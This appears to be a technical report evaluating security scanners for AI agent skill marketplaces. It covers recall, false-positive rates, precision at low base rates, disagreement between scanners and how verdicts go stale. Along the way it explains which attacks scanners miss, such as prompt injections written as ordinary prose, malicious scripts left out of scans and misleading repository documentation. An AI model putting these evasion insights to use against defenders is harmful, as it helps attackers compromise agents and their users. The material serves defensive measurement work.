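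These were simple classifiers, so other kinds of scanner may not fail in the same way. Hou and Yang saw a similar drop when they tested their trained classifier on skills by new authors. An LLM judge usually isn't trained on these collections, so it has less opportunity to learn their styles, but its developers can still adjust the rest of the scanner to suit them. Truong-Le and colleagues used 560 skills to choose alert thresholds and develop patterns for scoring sandbox runs, then tested on another 140 from the same three public sources. They ensured that no exact copies appeared in both groups, but didn't check for near copies. The full system's F1 of 0.89 could therefore be lower on skills from a new source.

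### A scanner and its related test set

Scanners with fixed rules can also do unusually well on particular collections. One of the three held-out sources was SkillFortifyBench, which is related to a scanner called SkillFortify. Wang, Liu and colleagues report that SkillFortify caught 25.3% of all the held-out malicious skills and flagged 49.9% of the benign ones. They also give its results without SkillFortifyBench, which makes it possible to work out how it did on each part:

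| Test skills | Malicious skills caught | Benign skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SkillFortifyBench | 87 of 90 (97%) | 0 of 90 (0%) |
| The other two sources | 125 of 749 (17%) | 272 of 455 (60%) |

SkillFortify looks nearly perfect on the related collection, but on the other two it flagged a much larger share of the benign skills than of the malicious ones. Wang, Liu and colleagues caution that this difference isn't evidence of memorisation. A scanner's rules and a related test set may reflect the same ideas about what an attack looks like. Either way, a buyer should put little weight on a scanner's results on a collection made for it.

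### Three recall figures for Cisco's scanner

Studies often use Cisco's scanner as a comparison. Its recall without a language model was 91% in one study, 35.6% in another and 2.5% in a third.

| Study | Recall | Benign skills flagged | What counted as a flag | What the scanner read | Malicious skills in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truong-Le and colleagues | 91% | 55% | Any alert | The skill's files | 80, roughly half from MalSkillBench |
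| Guo and colleagues | 35.6% | 9.6% | Not stated | The skill's files | 3,944, mostly generated |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues | 2.5% | 1.1% | A high or critical alert | SKILL.md only | 839 from the three held-out sources |

Much of the 91% comes from the threshold Truong-Le and colleagues used, which counted a skill as malicious if the scanner raised even one alert. The median number of alerts was one for both malicious and benign skills, so this rule flagged at least half of each group.

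Wang, Liu and colleagues counted only alerts that the scanner rated high or critical. Including medium alerts raised recall on their full collection from 6.4% to 12.7% and the false-positive rate from 0.8% to 2.5%. Guo and colleagues don't say which alerts they counted. Their false-positive rate is between those of the other two studies, which would be consistent with an intermediate threshold, but the studies also used different benign skills.

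The scanner's 2.5% detection rate is partly due to the choice of test skills. It caught 6.4% of the full collection of 7,505 malicious skills, so skills from the held-out sources were harder to detect than average. But the choice of skills can't explain the whole gap between 6.4% and the 35.6% that Guo and colleagues measured, because the two studies share thousands of skills.

The full collection includes 3,426 malicious skills from MalSkillBench. Cisco's scanner caught about 480 skills in the whole collection, so it caught at most 14% of the MalSkillBench skills. In the test by Guo and colleagues, it caught 1,403 of the original 3,944. Wang, Liu and colleagues had removed 518 of the 3,944 as duplicates or because of conflicting labels. Even if the scanner caught all 518 in the test by Guo and colleagues, it must have caught at least 885 of the remaining 3,426, or 26%, which is a larger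 share of the same skills than it caught in the full collection.

The scanner's recall on these 3,426 skills was therefore at least 26% in one study and at most 14% in the other. The difference must come from how the researchers ran the scanner. One likely reason is the threshold. Another is that Wang, Liu and colleagues gave the scanner only SKILL.md, to match the input of their text classifiers, so it did not receive the separate scripts that contain many of MalSkillBench's attacks. A smaller difference is that they used an older version of YARA than the scanner calls for.

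Giving a scanner only SKILL.md can make some attacks impossible to detect. Four AgentTrap records for a spreadsheet skill have identical SKILL.md files, but two are labelled malicious and two benign. The labels probably refer to other parts of the test cases. No scanner could tell the malicious records from the benign ones using that file alone, so Wang, Liu and colleagues excluded all four. The collection may still contain other skills that have a harmless SKILL.md but are labelled malicious because of a script.

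The 2.5% is therefore a poor estimate of the detection rate a user would get from running Cisco's scanner on complete skills. The 91% is also misleading, because few marketplaces could block every skill that raises even one alert. The 35.6% comes with a more manageable false-positive rate but depends heavily on the mix of attacks that Guo and colleagues chose to generate. Results from other tests described earlier include 29% on AgentTrap and 1% on the Skill-Inject attacks. A recall figure for this scanner means very little without the threshold, the files scanned and the false-positive rate.

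### What the rates mean when malicious skills are rare

On MalSkillBench, the full version of Sentry's scanner had a recall of 98.4% and a false-positive rate of 23.4%. If both rates held in the marketplace from the earlier example, which has 160 malicious skills among 100,000, the scanner would catch about 157 of the malicious skills and wrongly flag about 23,400 of the 99,840 benign ones.

In general, if p is the share of skills that are malicious, r is the recall and f is the false-positive rate, then

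precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f).

Here this gives

(0.0016 × 0.984) / (0.0016 × 0.984 + 0.9984 × 0.234) = 0.0067.

Only about 0.7% of the flags would be correct. On MalSkillBench, where about half the skills are malicious, the same scanner's precision was 80.5%. At five minutes per flagged skill, a reviewer would need nearly 2,000 hours to check them all, about a year of full-time work.

The assumed 160 reflects the share that Liu and colleagues confirmed, which is a lower bound. Other studies of ClawHub found much higher shares, and precision would rise accordingly:

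| Basis for the estimate | Malicious skills in 100,000 | Caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues' confirmed skills | 160 | 157 | 23,400 | 0.7% |
| Snyk's confirmed skills on ClawHub | 1,900 | 1,870 | 23,000 | 7.5% |
| Koi's first audit of ClawHub | 12,000 | 11,800 | 20,600 | 36% |

Even at the highest of these shares, almost two flags in three would be wrong.

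The scanner could still be useful as a first filter. If its recall held at 98.4%, only about three of the roughly 76,000 skills it passed would be malicious. That would reduce the share of malicious skills from one in 625 before the scan to about one in 30,000 among those that passed. But a marketplace that automatically blocked every flagged skill would remove almost a quarter of its benign skills.

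At the lowest share of malicious skills, a scanner with Sentry's recall would need a false-positive rate of about 0.16%, or roughly six in 4,000, for half of its flags to be right. Of the 12 configurations that Guo and colleagues tested, only VirusTotal had a lower rate, with four false alarms in 4,000. Snyk Agent Scan had the next lowest, with 82 in 4,000, about 13 times the required rate.

VirusTotal caught only 21.6% of MalSkillBench's malicious skills. On the imagined marketplace, it would find about 35 of the 160 malicious skills and raise about 100 false alarms, for a precision of 26%. Sentry's precision is far lower, at 0.7%. But VirusTotal's precision depends almost entirely on its very low false-positive rate, and there is reason to doubt that rate.

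### Benign skills that had already passed a screening

MalSkillBench's 4,000 popular benign skills had all already passed ClawHub's security screening. Guo and colleagues don't say which tools the screening used. If ClawHub used VirusTotal or a similar service, it may have removed benign skills that VirusTotal wrongly flags. The test would then leave out those false alarms, and VirusTotal's 0.1% false alarm rate would partly reflect ClawHub's screening.

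A small error in the measured false positive rate would greatly change a scanner's precision. If VirusTotal flags 1% of benign skills instead of 0.1%, its precision on the imagined marketplace falls from 26% to about 3%.

Some malicious skills may also have passed the screening, in which case correct flags on them were counted as false alarms. This probably matters little for scanners that raise many alarms. Even if 80 of the 4,000 skills were malicious and Sentry's scanner had flagged all 80, correcting the labels would only lower its false-positive rate from 23.4% to 21.9%.

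Guo and colleagues sensibly used popular skills, because a false alarm on one affects many users and attackers often imitate them. But popular skills may be longer or do more than the average skill, so a scanner's false-positive rate could be higher or lower on the rest of the marketplace.

Wang, Liu and colleagues applied a stricter standard. They didn't accept a skill as benign merely because a marketplace or scanner hadn't flagged it, and they kept MalSkillBench's benign skills out of their main collection. They accepted 2,251 of 48,217 candidate records, or less than 5%. This made the labels more trustworthy but left a much less varied set of benign skills. After they removed duplicates and conflicts, almost three quarters of the benign skills came from SkillTrustBench. The lack of variety probably contributed to the classifier's trouble with unfamiliar sources.

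Truong-Le and colleagues accepted weaker evidence that some skills were benign. They took two thirds of their benign skills from a public list of recommended skills, and nobody had independently checked those skills for malice.

A better way to measure false alarms would be to draw skills at random from a marketplace, including ones its screening rejected, and review them by hand. This would be slow, but the sample wouldn't need to be very large. With 1,000 benign skills, a measured false-alarm rate of 2% would be accurate to within about one percentage point.

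### How one type of attack can change the ranking

The choice of malicious skills can distort recall just as much. When Guo and colleagues tested scanners only on the 703 real skills in MalSkillBench, VirusTotal's recall rose to 87.9%, from 21.6% on the full collection. AI-Infra-Guard's fell from 86.6% to 74.0%, which took it from 65 points ahead of VirusTotal to 14 points behind.

VirusTotal's rise comes almost entirely from one type of attack. It caught 99.3% of the 609 real skills that deliver malware, but the published rates imply that it caught only about 13 of the other 94 (14%), for an overall recall of 87.9%. If half of the real skills delivered malware, instead of 87%, its overall recall would be about 57% at the same detection rates.

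VirusTotal's results also benefited from the timing of the test, because security companies had often had time to add the malware from these known campaigns to their databases. A user who installed one of these skills on the day it appeared might have had much less protection. To measure that, researchers would have to record VirusTotal's verdict when a skill is first published and compare it with what they later learn about the skill.

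The results on generated attacks should be considered alongside those on real skills, because neither set predicts the mix of attacks a marketplace will receive next year. The real skills overrepresent a few campaigns, while the generated ones give rare and common attacks roughly equal weight. Any fixed test is also likely to overstate how well a scanner will perform against attackers who adapt to it.

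Separate recall figures for each type of attack are more useful than one overall figure, because a marketplace can weight them by the attacks it sees. But the samples are often too small to give precise figures. Among the real skills, only four types of harm have at least 15 examples, and credential theft, the second most common, has 33. VirusTotal caught three of those 33, which shows that it detects credential theft poorly, but its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 24%.

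## How do marketplaces use scanners, and why do the scanners disagree?

ClawHub collects findings from several scanners and has a language model turn them into one verdict. Another marketplace, skills.sh, publishes the results of three security companies side by side. In two large comparisons, most flagged skills had a flag from only one scanner. The scanners look for different things, read different files and have different thresholds for flagging a skill, so two scanners can disagree without either being wrong.

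### From upload to verdict on ClawHub

OpenClaw, the project that runs ClawHub, introduced automatic scanning in February 2026, after the first reports of malicious skills. When someone uploaded a skill, ClawHub packed its files into a ZIP archive with a record of the publisher and version history, then computed a hash of the archive. If VirusTotal's language model had already analysed that exact archive, ClawHub used the existing result. Otherwise it uploaded the archive for analysis. The same skill from another account would normally have had a different hash, because the archive included the publisher's details.

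The analysis came from Code Insight, a VirusTotal feature that is separate from its antivirus engines. Code Insight uses Google's Gemini 3 Flash to read SKILL.md first, then any scripts and resources it refers to (VirusTotal, 2026). It summarises what the skill does, including whether the skill downloads and runs outside code, reads sensitive data or tries to coerce the agent. Code Insight could therefore flag the "transcript helper" even though the folder contained no malware.

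ClawHub automatically approved skills rated benign, kept those rated suspicious available with a warning, and blocked downloads of those rated malicious. It rescanned all active skills daily. Publishers could email the security team about a false alarm. OpenClaw warned that a carefully written prompt injection might still get through. Between February and May, Unit 42 found and reported five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked, and OpenClaw then deleted them.

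By May, according to a mirrored copy of ClawHub's documentation, a Code Insight verdict could no longer hide a skill by itself. A match with a malicious signature in ClawHub's own static scanner still blocked the skill immediately and hid everything else by the same publisher.

IT Brief UK's *OpenClaw adds NVIDIA SkillSpector to ClawHub checks* (2026) reports that in June, ClawHub began checking each new version of a skill before publication instead of afterwards. It also began using ClawScan, a language-model system, for the final verdict, based on findings from ClawHub's static rules, VirusTotal and NVIDIA's SkillSpector, along with the skill's origin and moderation history. OpenClaw also gave every published skill a Skill Card that lists its publisher, source, capabilities and scan results.

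Later, OpenClaw's *Security Audits* page added Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard and described VirusTotal as a source of evidence about known malware. The current version lists only SkillSpector, AI-Infra-Guard and ClawScan's own risk analysis, although ClawHub may still use VirusTotal internally. ClawHub notes on its audit pages that ClawScan reads a skill without running it.

The appeal process has changed too. In the spring, publishers could request a rescan if they believed ClawHub had wrongly flagged a skill. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* now tells publishers whose version is blocked to download the stored scan results, fix the problem and upload a new version. Moderators can also lift a hold if they confirm a false alarm, and people locked out of their accounts can use an appeal form.

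### What skills.sh shows before installation

Vercel, a cloud company, runs skills.sh mainly as a directory of skills that stay in their authors' GitHub repositories. Three partners, Gen, Socket and Snyk, audit the skills, according to Vercel's *Automated security audits now available for skills.sh*. Socket scans code in Python, JavaScript and more than ten other languages. Snyk's *Securing the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) describes combining fixed rules with several LLM judges and running new evaluations as its detectors improve.

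Vercel hides skills flagged as malicious from its leaderboard and search results. Users who follow a direct link to such a skill see a warning before installing it. The installer also shows the audit results and risk levels, which leaves more of the decision to the user than ClawHub's block does.

Snyk reports that its detectors for the most serious issues raised no false alarms on the 100 most popular legitimate skills. With a sample that small, the actual false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3%, and popular skills may differ from the rest of the directory.

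### SkillSpector's rules, model and score

The documentation for NVIDIA's *SkillSpector* describes two passes. The first applies fixed rules to every file in a skill. It searches for suspicious text, checks for risky function calls, traces credentials to network requests and applies YARA rules for known malware. It also looks up the skill's software dependencies in a public vulnerability database. Altogether, SkillSpector has 64 patterns in 16 categories.

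The second pass is optional and uses a language model. Help Net Security's *SkillSpector* describes the model as reading flagged code in context, removing false alarms and explaining the remaining findings. When Mecca and colleagues added Claude Sonnet 5, the share of Skill-Inject attacks that SkillSpector identified rose from about 30% to 99%. In the version they tested, the model must also have found attacks that the rules had missed, because reviewing flagged code alone could not have raised that share.

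SkillSpector then calculates a risk score:

S = m × (50c + 25h + 10d + 5l),

where c, h, d and l are the numbers of critical, high, medium and low findings. The multiplier m is 1.3 if the skill contains executable scripts and 1 otherwise. The scale runs from 0 to 100. Up to 20 means "safe", 21 to 50 means "caution", and anything higher means "do not install".

If the video skill's SKILL.md contained a command to download and run a script, that one high-severity finding alone would give a score of 25, or "caution". Two high-severity findings would give 50, still "caution", but adding any executable script to the folder would raise the score to 65 and change the advice to "do not install". If the instruction to get the helper were in ordinary prose, the rules might not match anything, and the skill would score 0 unless the model flagged it.

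Because the score adds up findings, a complicated skill can score highly without containing an attack. Ten medium findings are enough to reach 100.

NVIDIA says that SkillSpector's model pass raises precision to about 87%, but its documentation doesn't identify the skills tested or give the number that had problems. SkillSpector looks for weaknesses caused by carelessness as well as attacks, so the figure doesn't mean that 87% of flagged skills are malicious.

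A scan can also be incomplete. Since NVIDIA's *SkillSpector v2.9.3* (2026), SkillSpector no longer stops the analysis when the model returns an unusable answer. It marks the affected part as skipped and keeps the other findings. A marketplace should therefore check that a scan finished before it treats a low score as reassuring.

### Five scanners and 27,111 skills

Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, collected 238,180 distinct skills from three marketplaces and GitHub. They compared the marketplaces' published scan results with Cisco's scanner and a GPT-5.3 analysis of their own. The scanners flagged very different shares of the skills:

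| Scanner | Share flagged on ClawHub | Share flagged on skills.sh |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw's own scanner | 41.9% | Not used |
| GPT-5.3 analysis | 38.8% | 27.3% |
| VirusTotal | 36.2% | Not used |
| Cisco | 16.7% | 14.0% |
| Gen | Not used | 13.8% |
| Snyk | Not used | 7.7% |
| Socket | Not used | 3.8% |

Some of the variation could come from the samples, because the scanners had not all processed the same skills. Holzbauer and colleagues therefore also looked at 27,111 skills from skills.sh that Gen, Snyk, Socket, Cisco and the GPT-5.3 analysis had all scanned. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them (31%), but all five flagged only 33 (0.12%). Of the flagged skills, 6,032 (72%) were flagged by only one scanner.

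The percentage agreement between two scanners also depends on whose flagged skills are used as the denominator. GPT-5.3 flagged 33% of the skills that Cisco's scanner flagged, but Cisco's scanner flagged only 10% of those that GPT-5.3 flagged, because GPT-5.3 flagged about three times as many skills in this group.

### Looking at the surrounding repository

A skill can look suspicious because the scanner checks it apart from its project. A command that changes a server's settings seems less odd in the repository of a server-management tool, where the documentation explains it. Holzbauer and colleagues tested whether such context could explain the flags.

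The study started with 8,153 skill-and-repository combinations that both Cisco's scanner and GPT-5.3 had flagged. After leaving out skills without a suitable repository, it sampled 3,000 and successfully copied the repositories for 2,887. A language model then checked whether each skill matched the project's documentation and code, and whether the repository itself looked malicious. This result made up 70% of a context score, and signs of maturity, such as the repository's age, activity and popularity, made up the other 30%.

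Only 15 of the 2,887 combinations (0.52%) remained suspicious. In 72% of the combinations, the skill's subject matched the repository's at least moderately well. The check cost about one cent per skill, so a marketplace could afford to run it regularly.

The result suggests that most of these flags were false alarms, but it doesn't mean that only 0.52% of the skills were malicious. The 15 cases include only skills that fitted the code in a repository that looked suspicious as a whole, so a malicious skill added to an otherwise respectable project would not be counted. Also, 121 combinations had a context score below 40 out of 100, so at least 106 with weak support from their repositories were not among the 15.

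The model also read only small samples of the repositories, with at most three code files and 100 lines from each. An attacker who controls a repository can write documentation that makes the video skill's helper look like a normal part of the project. Two researchers checked 18 repositories by hand and judged them all benign, but that result is still compatible with up to about 15% of the repositories being malicious.

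### ClawHub's 67,453 skills

*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) publishes scan results for 67,453 skills that were on ClawHub on 31 May 2026. SkillSpector flagged 48.7% of the skills, VirusTotal 7.7% and ClawHub's static rules 6.6%. Of the 35,600 skills flagged by at least one scanner, 82% were flagged by only one, and 468 skills were flagged by all three.

For each pair of scanners, Koc and colleagues divided the number of skills that both flagged by the number that at least one flagged. This overlap can't be high if one scanner flags far more skills than the other. The last column, calculated from their totals, gives the highest overlap each pair could have, which would occur if the scanner with fewer flags had flagged only skills that the other also flagged.

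| Pair | Flagged by both | Measured overlap | Highest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal and static rules | 586 | 6.5% | 85% |
| VirusTotal and SkillSpector | 3,286 | 9.4% | 16% |
| Static rules and SkillSpector | 3,511 | 10.4% | 13% |

VirusTotal and the static rules detect different skills, since they flagged similar numbers but few of the same ones. The static rules and SkillSpector have low overlap mostly because SkillSpector flagged so many skills, including 79% of those the static rules flagged. SkillSpector also produced 91% of the cases where only one scanner flagged a skill. A stricter SkillSpector threshold would have removed many of these disagreements.

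ClawScan, working mainly with GPT-5.5, judged 61.9% of the skills clean, 37.8% suspicious and 0.3% malicious. The scanners' flags were distributed very differently across these groups:

| ClawScan verdict | Skills | VirusTotal flagged | Static rules flagged | SkillSpector flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 4.4% | 3.2% | 32.7% |
| Suspicious | 25,504 | 12.7% | 12.0% | 75.3% |
| Malicious | 206 | 72.8% | 12.6% | 6.8% |

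Koc and colleagues attribute the last row to the scanners checking for different things. VirusTotal checks the files for known malware, while SkillSpector, as ClawHub uses it, examines instructions and declared capabilities. This is plausible, but missing results could also be part of the explanation. The table counts a missing or failed scan as no flag, and SkillSpector had no usable result for 1,247 skills, which could include all 192 malicious skills it didn't flag. The 6.8% is therefore weak evidence of how many malicious skills SkillSpector would have caught if every scan had finished.

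Koc and colleagues work for OpenClaw and NVIDIA, which develop ClawScan, the static rules and SkillSpector. They argue that the disagreement reflects different kinds of risk, not defects in the scanners. The data partly fit that explanation but lack the human labels needed to measure how often each scanner is wrong.

### Different definitions, files and thresholds

A risky skill can do harm, a vulnerable one has a weakness someone could exploit, and a malicious one is meant to cause harm. A skill can be risky without being vulnerable or malicious. For example, scald/granola copies meeting notes to the user's computer, using the login from the user's existing session. It scored 100 on SkillSpector, but ClawScan judged it clean because the access was disclosed and served the skill's purpose.

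ClawHub's audit of *GitHub Code Analyzer* found a vulnerability in a skill with a coherent purpose. The skill passed a user-supplied web address to the command line unsafely and sent code samples to an outside AI service. ClawHub advised users to review the skill before installing it. A vulnerability scanner should flag this skill, but a scanner that looks only for deliberate attacks should probably pass it.

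Policies differ on whether the same installation command is acceptable. Gen Agent Trust Hub rated a skill "safe" in its *agentaudit-skill* (2026) audit, although the skill's main installation method downloaded a script from the author's GitHub repository and ran it immediately. SkillSpector's rules classify that pattern as high severity. OpenClaw's rules for ClawHub prohibit such installers if users can't easily review what will run.

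Scanners also receive different files. Antivirus engines can examine programs that a text scanner can't read, but they extract little information from an ordinary sentence in SKILL.md. ClawHub currently rejects skills that contain compiled Python files because its version of AI-Infra-Guard can't inspect them. This also blocks some legitimate skills, but without the rule, a scanner might mark a skill as clean without reading its code.

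Researchers who reuse ClawHub's data may face a similar problem. The public dataset includes code files for only 10% of skills, while Holzbauer and colleagues found scripts in 44% of the ClawHub skills they collected in March. The marketplace had grown in the meantime, which may explain some of the difference, but the released data may also leave out files that the original scanners read.

A scanner's results can look inconsistent when a definition or threshold changes. VirusTotal flagged 36.2% of ClawHub skills in the first comparison and 7.7% in the second. ClawHub used Code Insight's language-model verdicts in the spring, while Koc and colleagues describe the VirusTotal results as coming from antivirus engines and reputation services. The two figures probably come from different VirusTotal products, although they also cover different sets of skills.

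### Agreement is not proof

Blocking a skill only when several scanners agree would have missed most of the 206 skills that ClawScan judged malicious on ClawHub. Requiring all three scanners to agree would have caught at most 14 of them, because SkillSpector flagged only 14. Requiring two of the three would have caught at most 34. Known malware can be reason enough to block a skill even if only one scanner recognises it.

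Unanimous flags were also a poor guide to ClawScan's verdict. Of the 468 skills that all three scanners flagged, at least 454 (97%) did not receive a malicious verdict from ClawScan. A legitimate security tool, for example, could easily set off all three scanners, so the 33 skills flagged unanimously on skills.sh may not all have been malicious.

ClawScan's verdicts can't show which scanner is right either. Its language model received the scanners' findings before it decided, so its agreement with a scanner isn't independent confirmation. SkillSpector may also use a language model, in which case both models could make the same mistake.

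ClawScan classified 50 skills as malicious that none of the three scanners had flagged. Koc and colleagues attribute these verdicts to information about the skills' origin and moderation history. Human reviewers would have to check a sample of these skills, along with skills that only one scanner flagged, to find out which method was right.

### What a single verdict leaves out

A block-or-allow label combines problems that call for different responses. Users should avoid a password stealer, while a publisher can often repair unsafe code. A powerful skill may need only a clear explanation of the access it requires.

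ClawHub's malicious label also covers skills that break its rules without attacking the user. For example, ClawHub blocked pkiv/browse, a browser-automation skill that openly promoted ways around CAPTCHAs and other checks against bots. Koc and colleagues compare the skill to the unwanted software that security companies classify separately from malware. Counting every blocked skill as malware would therefore overestimate the number of attacks.

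A pass verdict can also hide useful information. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *socket-scan* (2026) audit gave a skill a pass and the risk level "safe", but also labelled it with data exfiltration, prompt injection and unsafe credentials. The credential finding concerned a public demonstration key. A researcher would classify this skill as dangerous or safe depending on whether they counted labels or verdicts.

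ClawHub now reports an audit status and a risk level separately. The status indicates how the user should respond, and the risk level describes how much power the skill has when used as intended. For example, a skill that publishes posts to a user's account may have the status "review" and a medium risk level even if it shows no sign of malice. Each finding includes the relevant text and a recommendation, so the publisher can see what to correct.

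Koc and colleagues propose that reviewers for a future human-labelled dataset separately record a skill's purpose, likely behaviour, access, outside data destinations and handling of secrets before deciding on a verdict. Two reviewers could then agree that the video skill downloads an unidentified program but disagree about whether that justifies blocking it.

### A scan describes one moment

A clean result applies only to the files the scanner read, as they were at the time. ClawHub hosts the skills itself and scans each new version. Skills listed on skills.sh remain on GitHub, where an author can edit them after an audit and before a user installs them. Holzbauer and colleagues found that 21,800 skills listed by marketplaces were no longer at the recorded location in their repositories.

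A repository's owner can also change. Holzbauer and colleagues found seven abandoned repositories whose names someone else could have registered, affecting 121 listed skills. A marketplace that still followed the old links could then have delivered the new owner's files under the original listing. The affected skills had a median of 25 downloads and a maximum of 2,032. The researchers reserved the vulnerable account names and informed the marketplaces.

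A marketplace can reduce this risk by storing the files it scanned and delivering those exact files. It can also compare hashes before installation. NVIDIA signs every file in its verified skills, so a user can detect a later change, but a signature doesn't show that the original files were harmless. Signing was only a proposal for ClawHub when Koc and colleagues described its process.

A skill's file hash and signature don't cover a program on an outside page, such as the video skill's helper. Rescanning the unchanged folder may help if scanners have improved or a security company has since reported the address, but it won't show what the link now delivers. The marketplace has to check the linked program again, or require the skill to include the program's hash so the installer can verify the program before running it.

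A verdict can also change even if the skill and its links stay the same. In March, ClawHub reviewed *Claw Secure Auditor* (2026) with GPT-5-mini and found the skill suspicious because its documentation described features that the code didn't contain. By the end of May, GPT-5.5 had produced 99.6% of the verdicts in the ClawHub dataset. To compare an old result with a new one, a marketplace needs to keep the scan date, the hash of the files, and the versions of the scanner, model and policy that produced each verdict.
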